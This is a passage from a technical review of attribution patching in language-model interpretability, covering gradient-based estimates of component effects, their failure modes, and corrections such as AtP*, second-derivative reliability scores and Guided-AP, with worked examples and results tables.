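Underestimates do more damage to a shortlist, because exact patching never gets the chance to correct them.

### Edge attribution patching

The first systematic tests concerned *edges*, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Researchers look for a *circuit*, a small set of components and edges that carries out a task. Syed and colleagues used a gradient to estimate the effect of every edge, then kept the edges with the largest estimates. They called this *edge attribution patching*.

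They tested edge attribution patching on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out by hand. In *indirect object identification*, the model has to name the person who receives something. For example, it should continue "Anna and Tom sat down to eat, and Tom passed the salt to" with "Anna". The other two tasks were completing the documentation of a Python function and picking an end year later than a given start year. They treated the published circuits as correct and measured how well the scores separated edges inside the circuit from edges outside it. On two of the three tasks, edge attribution patching had a higher area under the curve than Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a much slower method that tests edges with actual patches.

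They then compared the estimates with exact effects on the Python task, which uses a small model, and found an R-squared of only 0.27. They took the fitted line's slope of 0.531 to mean that the estimates were about twice the true effects, but random scatter also flattens a fitted line. If this was an ordinary least-squares fit, the two sets of scores had almost the same spread, and the main problem was scatter. Some of the worst errors were overestimates for edges that start at the model's input embeddings, where the score rose steeply at first and then levelled off.

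Estimates can have a poor R-squared and still recover a circuit well. Suppose a model has ten edges. Seven have no effect, and their estimates are zero. The other three have exact effects of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and estimates of 3.0, 0.5 and 0.3. A line fitted to these ten points has an R-squared of 0.26, mostly because of the estimate of 3.0, yet the three edges with the highest estimates are exactly the three that have an effect. In addition, R-squared measures how well the estimates fit the exact effects, whereas Syed and colleagues measured recovery by comparing circuits with earlier human findings, which they admit are imperfect.

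Recovering most of a circuit may still not be enough. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) tested whether circuits were *faithful*, meaning that they keep the model's original behaviour when the activations on every edge outside the circuit are replaced with their values from the contrasting prompt. The model was GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 32,491 edges. On one task, continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, edge attribution patching missed the connection from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, and its circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. With 100 or 200 edges, removing the parts that weren't connected to the input and output left nothing.

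*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this kind of test, with four tasks and circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of a model's edges. The two best approaches to finding circuits were gradient-based attribution and learning which edges to keep by optimisation. So the estimates are useful by the stricter standard too, even though a single missing edge can ruin a circuit.

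### Two sources of false negatives

Kramár and colleagues (2024) studied why gradients miss important components, using open Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found two causes, proposed a fix for each, and called the resulting method AtP*.

*Saturated attention* is the logistic example in a real network. An attention head scores each position in the text that it can attend to by comparing a *key* from that position with a *query* from the current position. The softmax function then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, the weight on its position is exactly a logistic function of that key's score. A head that already gives 99% of its weight to one word is on the flat part of the curve, so the gradient for that word's key is tiny even when replacing the key would shift the head's attention elsewhere.

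AtP* calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what happens afterwards:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(w) \cdot (w_{\text{patched}} - w),$$

where $w$ is the list of attention weights. In the logistic example, this would replace the estimated change of −0.07 with the true −0.99. For all queries and keys together, the extra work comes to less than two forward passes.

*Cancellation* arises because a component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can nearly offset each other. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates only the indirect effect, by 10%, the estimate becomes $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true total.

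To disrupt the cancellation, AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect runs through the seventh. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is $(1.00 + 0 + 10 \times 0.01)/11 = 0.10$. It matches the true effect exactly only because of the numbers in this example, but the estimate only has to be large enough to put the component on the shortlist.

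Kramár and colleagues judged methods by how many forward passes each needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching beat the alternatives they tried, such as patching components in blocks, and AtP* did better still. The second repair helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. They therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single pair of prompts, the attention repair alone for attention components over many prompts, and the plain estimate for neurons over many prompts. The tests covered only rankings, so they don't show how close the estimated effect sizes are to the true ones.

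### A bound on what remains missed

AtP* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues added a way to bound the size of the missed effects. The researcher sets aside the top-ranked components (1,024 in their demonstration) and draws random subsets of the rest, including each component with a fixed probability $p$. The researcher then patches each subset in a single forward pass.

After many such passes, every component has been in some subsets and not in others. The difference between the two averages estimates its effect:

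$$\hat I_i = \bar I_{\text{with } i} - \bar I_{\text{without } i}.$$

If subsets with a certain neuron change the score by −0.50 on average and subsets without it by −0.30, the neuron's effect is about −0.20. Welch's $t$-test is then used to check whether an effect of size $\theta$ or more can be ruled out at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%. The bound is the smallest $\theta$ that can be ruled out for every remaining component.

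The procedure assumes that the effect of patching a subset is roughly the sum of its members' separate effects. When components interact, the estimate for each one is off by about $p$ times the sum of its interactions with the others. A small $p$ reduces this bias, but the researcher then needs more passes because each component appears in fewer subsets. The bound takes much less compute to obtain for an average over many prompts than for a single pair, because each pass can use a different prompt.

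### How much reliability varies

Recent comparisons with exact patching show that a good result on one model is weak evidence about another. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) ran both methods on 100 indirect-object prompts in eight language models. It tested the outputs of attention layers, the outputs of MLP layers, and the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds. The table gives the correlation between estimated and exact effects for five of the models.

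| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.695 | 0.879 | 0.501 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |

The estimate is nearly as good as the exact audit for attention outputs in GPT-2 small, but useless for MLP outputs in GPT-2 large. This is partly because the network normalises the residual stream before most computations, rescaling it according to its overall spread. Patching something large changes that scale in a way that a linear estimate approximates poorly.

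Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' method, relevance patching, treats the scale as a constant during the backward pass and similarly simplifies the MLP's nonlinear function. It needs no more passes than attribution patching. With this method, the correlation for MLP outputs in GPT-2 large rises to 0.956, but no correlation in Qwen2-7B exceeds 0.63.

The accuracy of attribution patching also depends on the task. Zhang and Wang measured its average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The error ran from 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task. For Gemma-2-2B alone, it was 7% on comparing numbers and 52% on recalling facts.

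The clearest contrast comes from robotics. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions in five ways, such as swapping in synonyms, reversing directions ("left" for "right") or deleting the text. Using 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations, they estimated the effect of each layer in the part of the model that generates movements, then patched selected layers exactly.

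The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5, which is not significantly different from zero ($p = 0.49$). The worst errors in π0.5 were estimates with the wrong sign. In several layers the estimates were slightly positive, while the exact effects were strongly negative. Excluding these cases raised the correlation only to 0.097. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that nonlinear effects build up over the layers, but the two models differ in too many ways to say why only one of them is affected. Validating the method on GR00T N1.7 would not have revealed its failure on π0.5.

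The gradient estimate's accuracy can vary widely even between models with the same architecture and task. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters to track nested brackets five times, each with a different random seed. McCann then replaced each component's activation with its average over the dataset, a variant of patching, and compared the change in the model's loss (its prediction error) with the gradient estimate. The correlations for the five runs were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, 0.110 and 0.585.

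The five correlations show that the estimates were unreliable in these models, but not that they are systematically backwards. Three of the correlations are negative, but each comes from only ten components, and a correlation across ten points has to be about 0.63 in size to be statistically significant. The models were also not fully independent, because four of them reused the first one's input and output weights.

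McCann's explanation is that training had nearly finished, so the loss was close to its minimum and the gradients were small and noisy. The logistic example shows how this can happen. Suppose $M(a)$ is the probability of the right answer and the loss is $-\log M(a)$. Moving the activation from 5 to −5 raises the loss by 5, but the gradient at 5 predicts a rise of only 0.07. If a model is almost always right, its gradients are small everywhere. This can't be the full explanation, because McCann got a correlation of just 0.05 in Pythia-70m, a small language model that is often unsure of the next word, though that figure comes from only six layers.

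### Integrated gradients

Both the logistic example and McCann's models have a gradient that is misleading at the starting point but informative further along. *Integrated gradients*, an older method for explaining neural networks, averages the gradient over the whole path from $a$ to $a + d$:

$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t d) \cdot d \; dt \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{k=1}^{S} \nabla M(a + t_k d) \cdot d,$$

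where $t_1, \dots, t_S$ are evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. In the logistic example, five points at 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 have an average slope of 0.0991. Multiplying by −10 gives −0.991, and the true effect is −0.987.

With 32 points, McCann's correlations rose above 0.9995 for all five seeds, and to 0.98 for Pythia-70m. Because the first part of the formula is an equality, a near-perfect match only shows that 32 points are enough to approximate the integral, and McCann accordingly treats the result as a check on the arithmetic. This version is a poor proxy because it needs 32 forward and backward passes for each component, while a single patched forward pass would give the exact answer. Zhang and Wang estimate that a ten-point version, applied separately to every attention head, takes about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for models with at least 8 billion parameters.

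Hanna and colleagues use a version that does save compute. They blend the two prompts' input embeddings in different proportions, run the model on each blend and compute the gradients for all edges together. Five blends are enough, so this takes about five times as much compute as the plain estimate, however many edges there are. However, everything in the network changes at once from one blend to the next, so the equality no longer holds for each edge separately.

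On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the scores from averaged gradients had a correlation above 0.8 with exact effects, consistently higher than those from plain edge attribution patching. Their total error was not consistently smaller, and they ranked effects less accurately over all edges, but more accurately among the top 50 or so, which matter most for a circuit. The selected edges still need checking, because on the indirect-object task, circuits from either gradient method recovered only about 60% of the model's behaviour, while circuits from exact patching recovered more than 80%.

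### Shortlisting with exact checks

The evidence supports using attribution patching to decide what to patch first, but not reporting its estimates as measured effects or concluding from a small estimate that a component is unimportant. Syed and colleagues reached a similar view in 2023, when they found that running ACDC on the edges their method selected gave better circuits than their method alone.

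A researcher with one pair of prompts and 10,000 components could proceed like this:

1. Estimate all 10,000 effects, with two forward passes and one backward pass.
2. Patch the 100 components with the largest estimates, which removes the false positives.
3. Patch 300 of the other 9,900, chosen at random.
4. Compare estimated and exact effects in both groups.

This takes about 400 passes instead of 10,000. The random sample in step 3 is useful for detecting when the estimates fail across the board. If they are as uninformative as they were for π0.5, large effects will turn up among the supposedly unimportant components about as often as on the shortlist. The researcher can then go back to exact patching, or try to correct the estimates using second derivatives or the errors found in the sample.

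The sample is much worse at ruling out a few important misses. If none of the 300 has a large effect, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the remaining components do, but 1% of 9,900 is 99 components. A missing connection like the one in the plural-verb task could easily be among them. If the components don't interact too strongly, the random subsets from Kramár and colleagues work better here because each pass tests many components at once.

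## Detecting and correcting bad estimates with second derivatives

Attribution patching is inaccurate when the slope of the output score changes between the original activation and the patched one. The second derivative measures how fast the slope is changing at the starting point, so it can roughly indicate the error without an exact patch. Zhang and Wang use the second derivative both to flag unreliable estimates and to correct them. The correction is very accurate on some tasks, but for any single component it takes more compute than the exact patch it is meant to replace.

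### The quadratic term and the remainder

Adding one more term to the Taylor expansion splits the error of the estimate in two:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d + \Phi(d).$$

Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of the score $M$ with respect to every pair of numbers in the activation. The first part, the *quadratic term*, captures how the score curves at the starting point. If the activation is a single number, this term is half the second derivative times $d^2$. The remainder $\Phi$ comes from changes in the curvature along the way. For small patches, it shrinks with the cube of the patch's size, so the quadratic term makes up most of the error.

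The *reliability score* compares the quadratic term with the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\left|\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d\right|}{|\hat\Delta|}.$$

Despite the metric's name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. At a value of 1, the omitted term is as large as the estimate and could double or cancel it. Zhang and Wang mostly use a threshold of 0.3.

In the logistic example, the estimated effect of moving the activation from 5 to −5 was −0.066, while the true effect was −0.987. The second derivative at 5 is −0.00656, so the quadratic term is $\tfrac12 \times (-0.00656) \times 100 = -0.328$. The reliability score is $0.328/0.066$, or about 4.9, far above the threshold. Adding the quadratic term to the estimate gives −0.39, which is closer but still misses 60% of the effect.

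### Two backward passes instead of a Hessian

The residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers at each position, so its Hessian would have nearly 17 million entries. A *Hessian-vector product* gives the quadratic term without building that table:

1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient $g = \nabla M(a)$, and keep the record of the computation so that $g$ can itself be differentiated.
2. Multiply $g$ by $d$, which gives a single number, and run a second backward pass from that number. The result is $Hd$.
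3. Multiply $Hd$ by $d$ and halve it.

The two-number attention head in the previous section had a gradient of $(0.5, -2)$, a difference of $(1, 0.3)$ and an estimated effect of −0.1. If the second backward pass gives $Hd = (0.4, -1)$, the quadratic term is $\tfrac12(0.4 \times 1 - 1 \times 0.3) = 0.05$. The reliability score is then 0.5 and the corrected estimate is −0.05.

### Correcting in several steps

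A single correction fails in the logistic example because neither derivative at 5 reflects the steep middle of the curve. The multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps and recalculates both derivatives at the start of each one:

$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\nabla M(a_{k-1}) \cdot \frac{d}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\, d^\top H(a_{k-1})\, d\right], \qquad a_{k-1} = a + \frac{k-1}{K}\, d.$$

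For the logistic function, two steps give −1.37, three give −0.95 and five give −0.99. Two steps overshoot because the second starts at 0, where the function is steepest and its second derivative is zero. In general, the upper bound on the remainder shrinks with the square of the number of steps, $K$, so using five steps divides the bound by 25 but takes five times the compute.

### Curvature at the component and beyond it

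Earlier fixes change how gradients pass through specific operations. AtP* recalculates attention weights, and *GIM* (2025) adjusts the gradient through the softmax function. Zhang and Wang argue that these local fixes are incomplete because the error depends on everything between the component and the output.

For an MLP neuron, let $z$ be its input, $f(z)$ its output, and $h$ the rest of the network, so that $M = h(f(z))$. The chain rule gives

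$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = h'(f(z))\, f''(z) + h''(f(z))\, f'(z)^2.$$

The neuron's own curvature, $f''(z)$, predicts little by itself, because $h'$ can enlarge it, reverse its sign or reduce it to almost nothing, and the second term depends on curvature in later layers. An attention head's output has no activation function of its own, so all the curvature comes from later layers. In three model families, the full second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large as $f''$, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. When Zhang and Wang used $\tfrac12 f''(z)d^2$ as the correction, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than with no correction.

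Most of the error for neurons seems to come from the neuron's own nonlinearity, $f$, and a researcher can avoid it without extra computation by taking the gradient at the neuron's output instead of its input. In Pythia-410M, the paper reports a median error of 35.2% with the gradient taken at the input and 4.3% with it taken at the output. The exact effect is the same in both cases, because replacing the input with its contrasting value also replaces the output. The comparison with the local correction doesn't show that later layers cause most of the error, because that correction omits $h'$ and so measures the curvature of the neuron's output, not of the model's score.

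The case for curvature in later layers is much stronger for attention heads. A Hessian-vector product includes that curvature, and a single correction using it reduced the median error for heads by 72% to 90% in four models.

### Results in five model families

Zhang and Wang tested the method on GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They swapped names in the indirect-object prompts and replaced one token with a random one in the other tasks. The table gives the percentage error on the five components with the largest exact effects, measured as in the previous section.

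| Model | Task | Plain estimate | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Indirect object | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M | Indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Recalling facts | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Recalling facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
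| Llama-3.1-8B | Recalling facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Recalling facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |
| Pythia-410M | Recalling facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 |

One attention head in GPT-2 small detects repeated words. Its exact effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32. A single correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, which would put the head on a shortlist of 20.

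Better estimates also helped recover circuits. On the MIB benchmark, five-step corrections beat plain edge attribution patching on both measures of circuit quality in five of six settings.

On Pythia-410M's indirect-object task, a single correction more than doubled the error because the patches were too large for the quadratic approximation to hold. Three steps removed most of the added error, and using more than about five helped little.

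The results for recalling facts are harder to explain. If the remaining error came from the Taylor remainder, going from one step to five should reduce it sharply, but on Gemma-2-2B it fell only from 43.16% to 40.66%. Integrated gradients with ten points, applied to each component separately, had an error of 40.57%. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so it is suspicious that they agree with each other but are still far from the exact effect. The score may change too abruptly between the sampled points for either method to capture, or the gradients and the exact patches may measure slightly different interventions. The error on Pythia-410M's indirect-object task also stopped falling after about ten steps, at close to 18%.

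### The reliability score as an error detector

Zhang and Wang tested the score as a warning by using it to find relative errors above 50% among 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The area under the curve was 0.70. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the large errors (the *recall*), but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had a large error (the *precision*). That is about 520 correct flags, 920 false alarms and 60 missed errors. Elsewhere in the paper, the same threshold flags only 7% of components in the same model, so the share flagged must depend heavily on which components and prompts are sampled.

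These figures also imply that, among the flagged components, higher scores went with a *lower* chance of a large error. The area under the curve compares each component with a large error to each component without one. Pairs in which only the component with the large error is above the threshold contribute about 0.62. If scores within the flagged group were in random order, pairs with both components above the threshold would add another 0.14, for a total of at least 0.75. The actual total is 0.70. The threshold is still of some use on this model, but ranking the flagged components by score would be a mistake.

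The score looks much better in a second analysis, in which Zhang and Wang sorted components into quarters by the size of either the patch or the true effect. Outside the smallest quarter, the area under the curve was above 0.97 in every model they tested. Leaving out that quarter removes many of the hardest cases, because the relative error of a tiny effect is a ratio of two tiny numbers. An estimate of 0.0001 for an effect of 0.0003 counts as a large error even though the difference has no practical importance. Sorting also means the score only has to separate components of similar size, whereas the pooled test compares small ones with large ones.

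The higher figure is more relevant for components that matter, but a researcher can't sort by true effect without first running the exact patches. Sorting by patch size is feasible because it requires only the activations from the two prompts.

A low score can also be badly misleading. When the logistic activation moved from 0 to −5, the estimate was −1.25 against a true effect of −0.49. The second derivative at 0 is exactly zero, so the reliability score is also zero, which marks the estimate as perfectly reliable even though it is about two and a half times the true effect. Five steps would correct the estimate to −0.50, but nobody would apply them to a component that had not been flagged.

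The formal guarantee covers such cases only loosely. It assumes that the second derivatives change no faster than some rate $L$ along the path from $a$ to $a+d$, in which case the remainder is at most $L\|d\|^3/6$. If $\alpha$ is this bound divided by the size of the quadratic term, then

$$(1-\alpha)\tilde R \;\le\; \frac{|\Delta - \hat\Delta|}{|\hat\Delta|} \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\tilde R.$$

This guarantee is informative when $\alpha$ is small. For the move from 5 to −5, $\alpha$ is about 13 even with the smallest valid $L$, so the guarantee only limits the error to 69 times the estimate. The actual error is 14 times the estimate. For the move from 0 to −5, the quadratic term is zero and $\alpha$ is undefined.

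$L$ is unknown in a real network, so Zhang and Wang estimated it from Hessian-vector products at three points along each path. This method can only underestimate $L$. The resulting bound on the remainder failed for 18% of the head and prompt combinations in GPT-2 small and 5% in Gemma-2-2B.

The reliability score is itself a proxy for another proxy's error. Its mechanism is sound, but individual scores correlate moderately with the true relative error, with a rank correlation of 0.48 in the Pythia-410M test. The score is more useful for flagging doubtful estimates than for confirming good ones.

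### Screen, flag and fix

Zhang and Wang combine the tools in a three-step procedure:

1. *Screen* all components with attribution patching.
2. *Flag* those whose reliability score exceeds the threshold.
3. *Fix* the flagged estimates with a one-step or multi-step correction.

On GPT-2's indirect-object task, they report that correcting only the components with scores above 0.1 achieved 91% of the benefit of correcting everything, with 26% of the compute. That 26% can't include the compute needed to calculate every score. The numerator of the score is the size of the quadratic term, so computing a component's score also gives its one-step correction. Using scores to choose which components to correct therefore saves compute only if the correction takes more compute than the score, as a five-step correction does. But an exact patch takes only one forward pass, which is less than the score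 requires.

The procedure would make sense if one calculation could produce every component's quadratic term, as one backward pass produces every gradient, but a Hessian-vector product for all components together also includes the interactions between them. Giving each component's patch a random sign makes the interactions cancel on average over many repetitions. In a follow-up paper, Zhang and colleagues measured the noise that remains in Qwen3-8B and found that, with all 1,152 attention heads included, the noise in one repetition was 77 times the size of the quadratic term for the median head. Noise falls with the square root of the number of repetitions, so it would take about 6,000 repetitions just to make the noise as small as the term. Computing 1,152 separate products, one per head, would give every term without noise.

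In the follow-up's tests on Gemma-2-9B, a five-step correction of 256 MLP neurons took about 169 seconds per layer, while exact patching of all 14,336 neurons in the layer took between 53 and 125 seconds, depending on the task. Exact patching was faster partly because it can run in large batches. On the indirect-object task, the five-step correction reduced the total error from 1.47% to 1.31% of the total effect, while exact patching of the neurons with the largest estimates reduced it to 1.29% in under three seconds. A researcher who suspects that some estimates are wrong is usually better off patching those components exactly.

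## Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

Guided-AP, the method in the follow-up paper by Zhang and colleagues, uses a few exact patches to measure errors in the gradient estimates, then uses those errors to correct the remaining estimates. It can learn an error that many components share on a single prompt, or the error that each component tends to repeat over many prompts. Unlike the curvature-based correction of Zhang and Wang, it needs no second derivatives.

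### One shift for a whole prompt

In the single-prompt experiments, the components are all the MLP neurons in a layer (14,336 in Gemma-2-9B), and the budget is 256 exact patches per layer:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect from one gradient.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups (*strata*), and draw eight neurons at random from each. These 64 neurons are the *pilot*.
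3. Patch the pilot neurons and take the median of their errors.
4. Patch the 192 neurons outside the pilot that have the largest estimates.
5. Use the exact effect for every patched neuron, and add the median error to the estimate for every other neuron.

For an unpatched neuron $i$, the corrected estimate is therefore

$$\hat\Delta_i + \operatorname{median}_{j \in \text{pilot}}(\Delta_j - \hat\Delta_j).$$

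The median is the constant shift that minimises the total absolute error on the pilot, and a few huge errors barely move it.

Here is an invented layer with nine neurons and a budget of five patches.

| Neuron | Estimate | Exact effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1.40 | −0.60 |
| B | 1.20 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.32 | +0.12 |
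| F | 0.10 | 0.18 | +0.08 |
| G | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10 |
| H | 0.03 | 0.15 | +0.12 |
| I | 0.01 | 0.09 | +0.08 |

If the researcher simply patches the five largest estimates, A to E, the other four neurons keep a total absolute error of 0.38.

With Guided-AP, the researcher draws one pilot neuron from each group of three. Suppose these are B, D and H. Their errors are −0.30, 0.10 and 0.12, so the median is 0.10. The researcher uses the other two patches on A and C. Adding 0.10 to the estimates for E, F, G and I leaves a total error of 0.06. Any other draw would give a shift between 0.08 and 0.12 and a total error of at most 0.12. The mean of the pilot errors would not work, because B's error lowers it to −0.03, which has the wrong sign for all four unpatched neurons.

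Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with a baseline that uses the same runtime to patch wherever the estimates are largest. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower on indirect-object identification, 20% lower on subject–verb agreement and 26% lower on recalling facts. Guided-AP beat the baseline on at least 96 of the 100 prompts in each task. The reductions were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover only 1% of a layer.

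This works even when the errors don't lean strongly in one direction. In about half of the combinations of prompt and layer on Gemma, fewer than three quarters of the errors had the same sign. Rounding explains little of the shared error. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the scores with more precise arithmetic, the reductions on Gemma fell to between 10% and 23%, but refitting the shift to the more precise values brought them back to between 16% and 25%.

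The practical benefit is modest because the errors were already small. In the indirect-object comparison from the previous section, Guided-AP reduced the total error to 0.95% of the total effect, compared with 1.29% for patching the largest estimates in about the same time. A researcher who only wants a shortlist gains almost nothing, since both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

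The time the correction saves depends on the accuracy required. On the indirect-object task, the baseline needed 2,416 patches and 16 seconds per layer to bring the average error on Gemma below 1%, compared with 2 seconds for Guided-AP. On subject–verb agreement, the baseline needed only 32 patches and was faster than Guided-AP. On factual recall, Guided-AP didn't reach 1%.

### Learning the shift from the wrong neurons

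The pilot uses a quarter of the budget on neurons that mostly have tiny effects. Patching the largest estimates also reveals errors, so a separate pilot might be unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a control experiment. They used all 256 patches on the largest estimates, then shifted every other estimate by the median error. The table shows the resulting errors on Gemma-2-9B relative to patching alone.

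| Task | Patching alone | Shift from the same patches | Guided-AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 1.00 | 1.93 | 0.83 |
| Recalling facts | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.81 |

The shortcut made the estimates worse in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. On subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-32B, the error was about 3.9 times as high as with no shift, based on the reported percentages.

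In the invented layer, the errors for A to E have a median of −0.10 because the gradient overestimates the three largest effects. The other four neurons have positive errors, so shifting their estimates by −0.10 raises their total error from 0.38 to 0.78. A neuron may have a large estimate partly because the gradient exaggerates its effect, so its error is a poor guide to the typical neuron's error.

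A larger sample doesn't make up for targeted selection. On Gemma, a stratified random pilot of 16 neurons lowered the error by 17% to 25%, while 256 targeted measurements nearly doubled it on the indirect-object task. Random selection matters much more than stratification, since pilots drawn uniformly from the whole layer worked about as well.

If labels are gathered only where a proxy's output looks interesting, they can be used to estimate its errors there, but the same estimate can be badly wrong elsewhere. Medical researchers call a version of this problem *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 patients have a cancer scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which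 finds cancer in 5.

Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. But if the biopsied patients are typical of others with the same scan result, there are about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones. The true sensitivity is then about $67/117$, or 57%. The scan's specificity, the share of healthy patients with normal results, appears to be 58% but is really about 91%.

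### Errors that recur across prompts

With many prompts from one task, a researcher can learn how far off the estimates are for each component. Zhang and colleagues did this for the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On each of 50 calibration prompts, they patched the 32 heads with the largest estimates and recorded the errors, 1,600 in total. On new prompts, they used these errors to choose which heads to patch and to correct the estimate of each head's average effect.

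Choosing what to patch requires knowing the size of the error, but correcting an estimate also requires knowing its sign. Suppose one head's error is +0.5 on half of the prompts and −0.5 on the other half, while a second head's error is always +0.2. The first head is the better one to patch, since each patch removes an error of size 0.5. A constant correction wouldn't help it, because its average error is zero. The second head doesn't need patching, because adding 0.2 to its estimate removes the error.

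Guided-AP chooses heads by predicting the size of each head's error from its current estimate and past errors. Zhang and colleagues projected the compute needed to analyse 10,000 prompts, including calibration, and compared methods at equal totals. With 16 patches per prompt, learned selection lowered the error on the indirect-object task by 12% in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B. On recalling facts, it raised the error by 20% and 18%, because the heads with the largest estimates already included those with the largest errors. With 128 patches per prompt, the results ranged from a 2% increase in error to a 12% decrease.

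Guided-AP corrects its estimate of a head's average effect by averaging the head's estimates over the new prompts and adding the head's mean error from calibration, without patching the new prompts. The table shows the change in error relative to the uncorrected averages.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | −75% | −79% |
| Subject–verb agreement | −19% | −25% |
| Indirect object | +5% | +52% |

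On factual recall, Guided-AP had calibration data for only 13% to 18% of the heads and left the rest uncorrected, so the corrected heads must have accounted for at least three quarters of the total error. The gains on subject–verb agreement were not statistically reliable.

Subtracting a correction $c$ from an average with error $e$ reduces the error only if $c$ has the same sign as $e$ and is less than twice as large. If the error is +0.2, a correction of +0.3 still helps because it leaves an error of −0.1, but +0.5 leaves −0.3 and −0.1 leaves +0.3. This tolerance explains how imperfect calibration data could work so well for recalling facts.

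Zhang and colleagues think selection bias caused the failure on the indirect-object task. For example, suppose a head's estimate is large on 20 of 100 prompts, with an error (exact value minus estimate) of −0.2, and small on the other 80, with an error of +0.1. The mean error is +0.04. If the researcher calibrates only on the prompts with large estimates, the learned correction is −0.2, and adding it to every estimate increases the mean error from 0.04 to 0.24. Calibrating on more prompts with large estimates would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong correction.

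Another version of the method supports this diagnosis. It learned from rough curvature estimates for every head on every calibration prompt, so it avoided this selection bias. It reduced the error on the same task and model by about 8%. On fact recall, where selection did less damage, it reduced the error by only 46%.

Selection bias affects heads that rank among the top 32 on only some of the 50 calibration prompts. A head that ranks there on all 50 has no such bias, because its mean error covers every prompt. A researcher could avoid the bias by first choosing heads by their average estimates, then patching each one on randomly drawn prompts. With 1,600 patches, 160 heads could be tested on ten prompts each.

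### The difference estimator

The corrected average has a long history in statistics. Let $N$ be the number of prompts with estimates and $s$ a sample of $n$ prompts on which the researcher has also patched the component. The estimated average effect is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\hat\Delta_p + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p \in s}(\Delta_p - \hat\Delta_p).$$

The first term is the proxy's average and the second is its mean error on the sample. Survey statisticians call this the *difference estimator*, which Cassel, Särndal and Wretman described in 1976. It is also the simplest case of *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to combine many machine-learning predictions with a few trusted measurements. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the two formulas are identical. Angelopoulos and colleagues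 had already noted the connection.

The estimator is unbiased if the sample is random. The expected mean error in the sample then equals the mean error over all prompts, and adding that to the mean estimate gives the mean exact effect. This holds however bad the proxy is, under two conditions:

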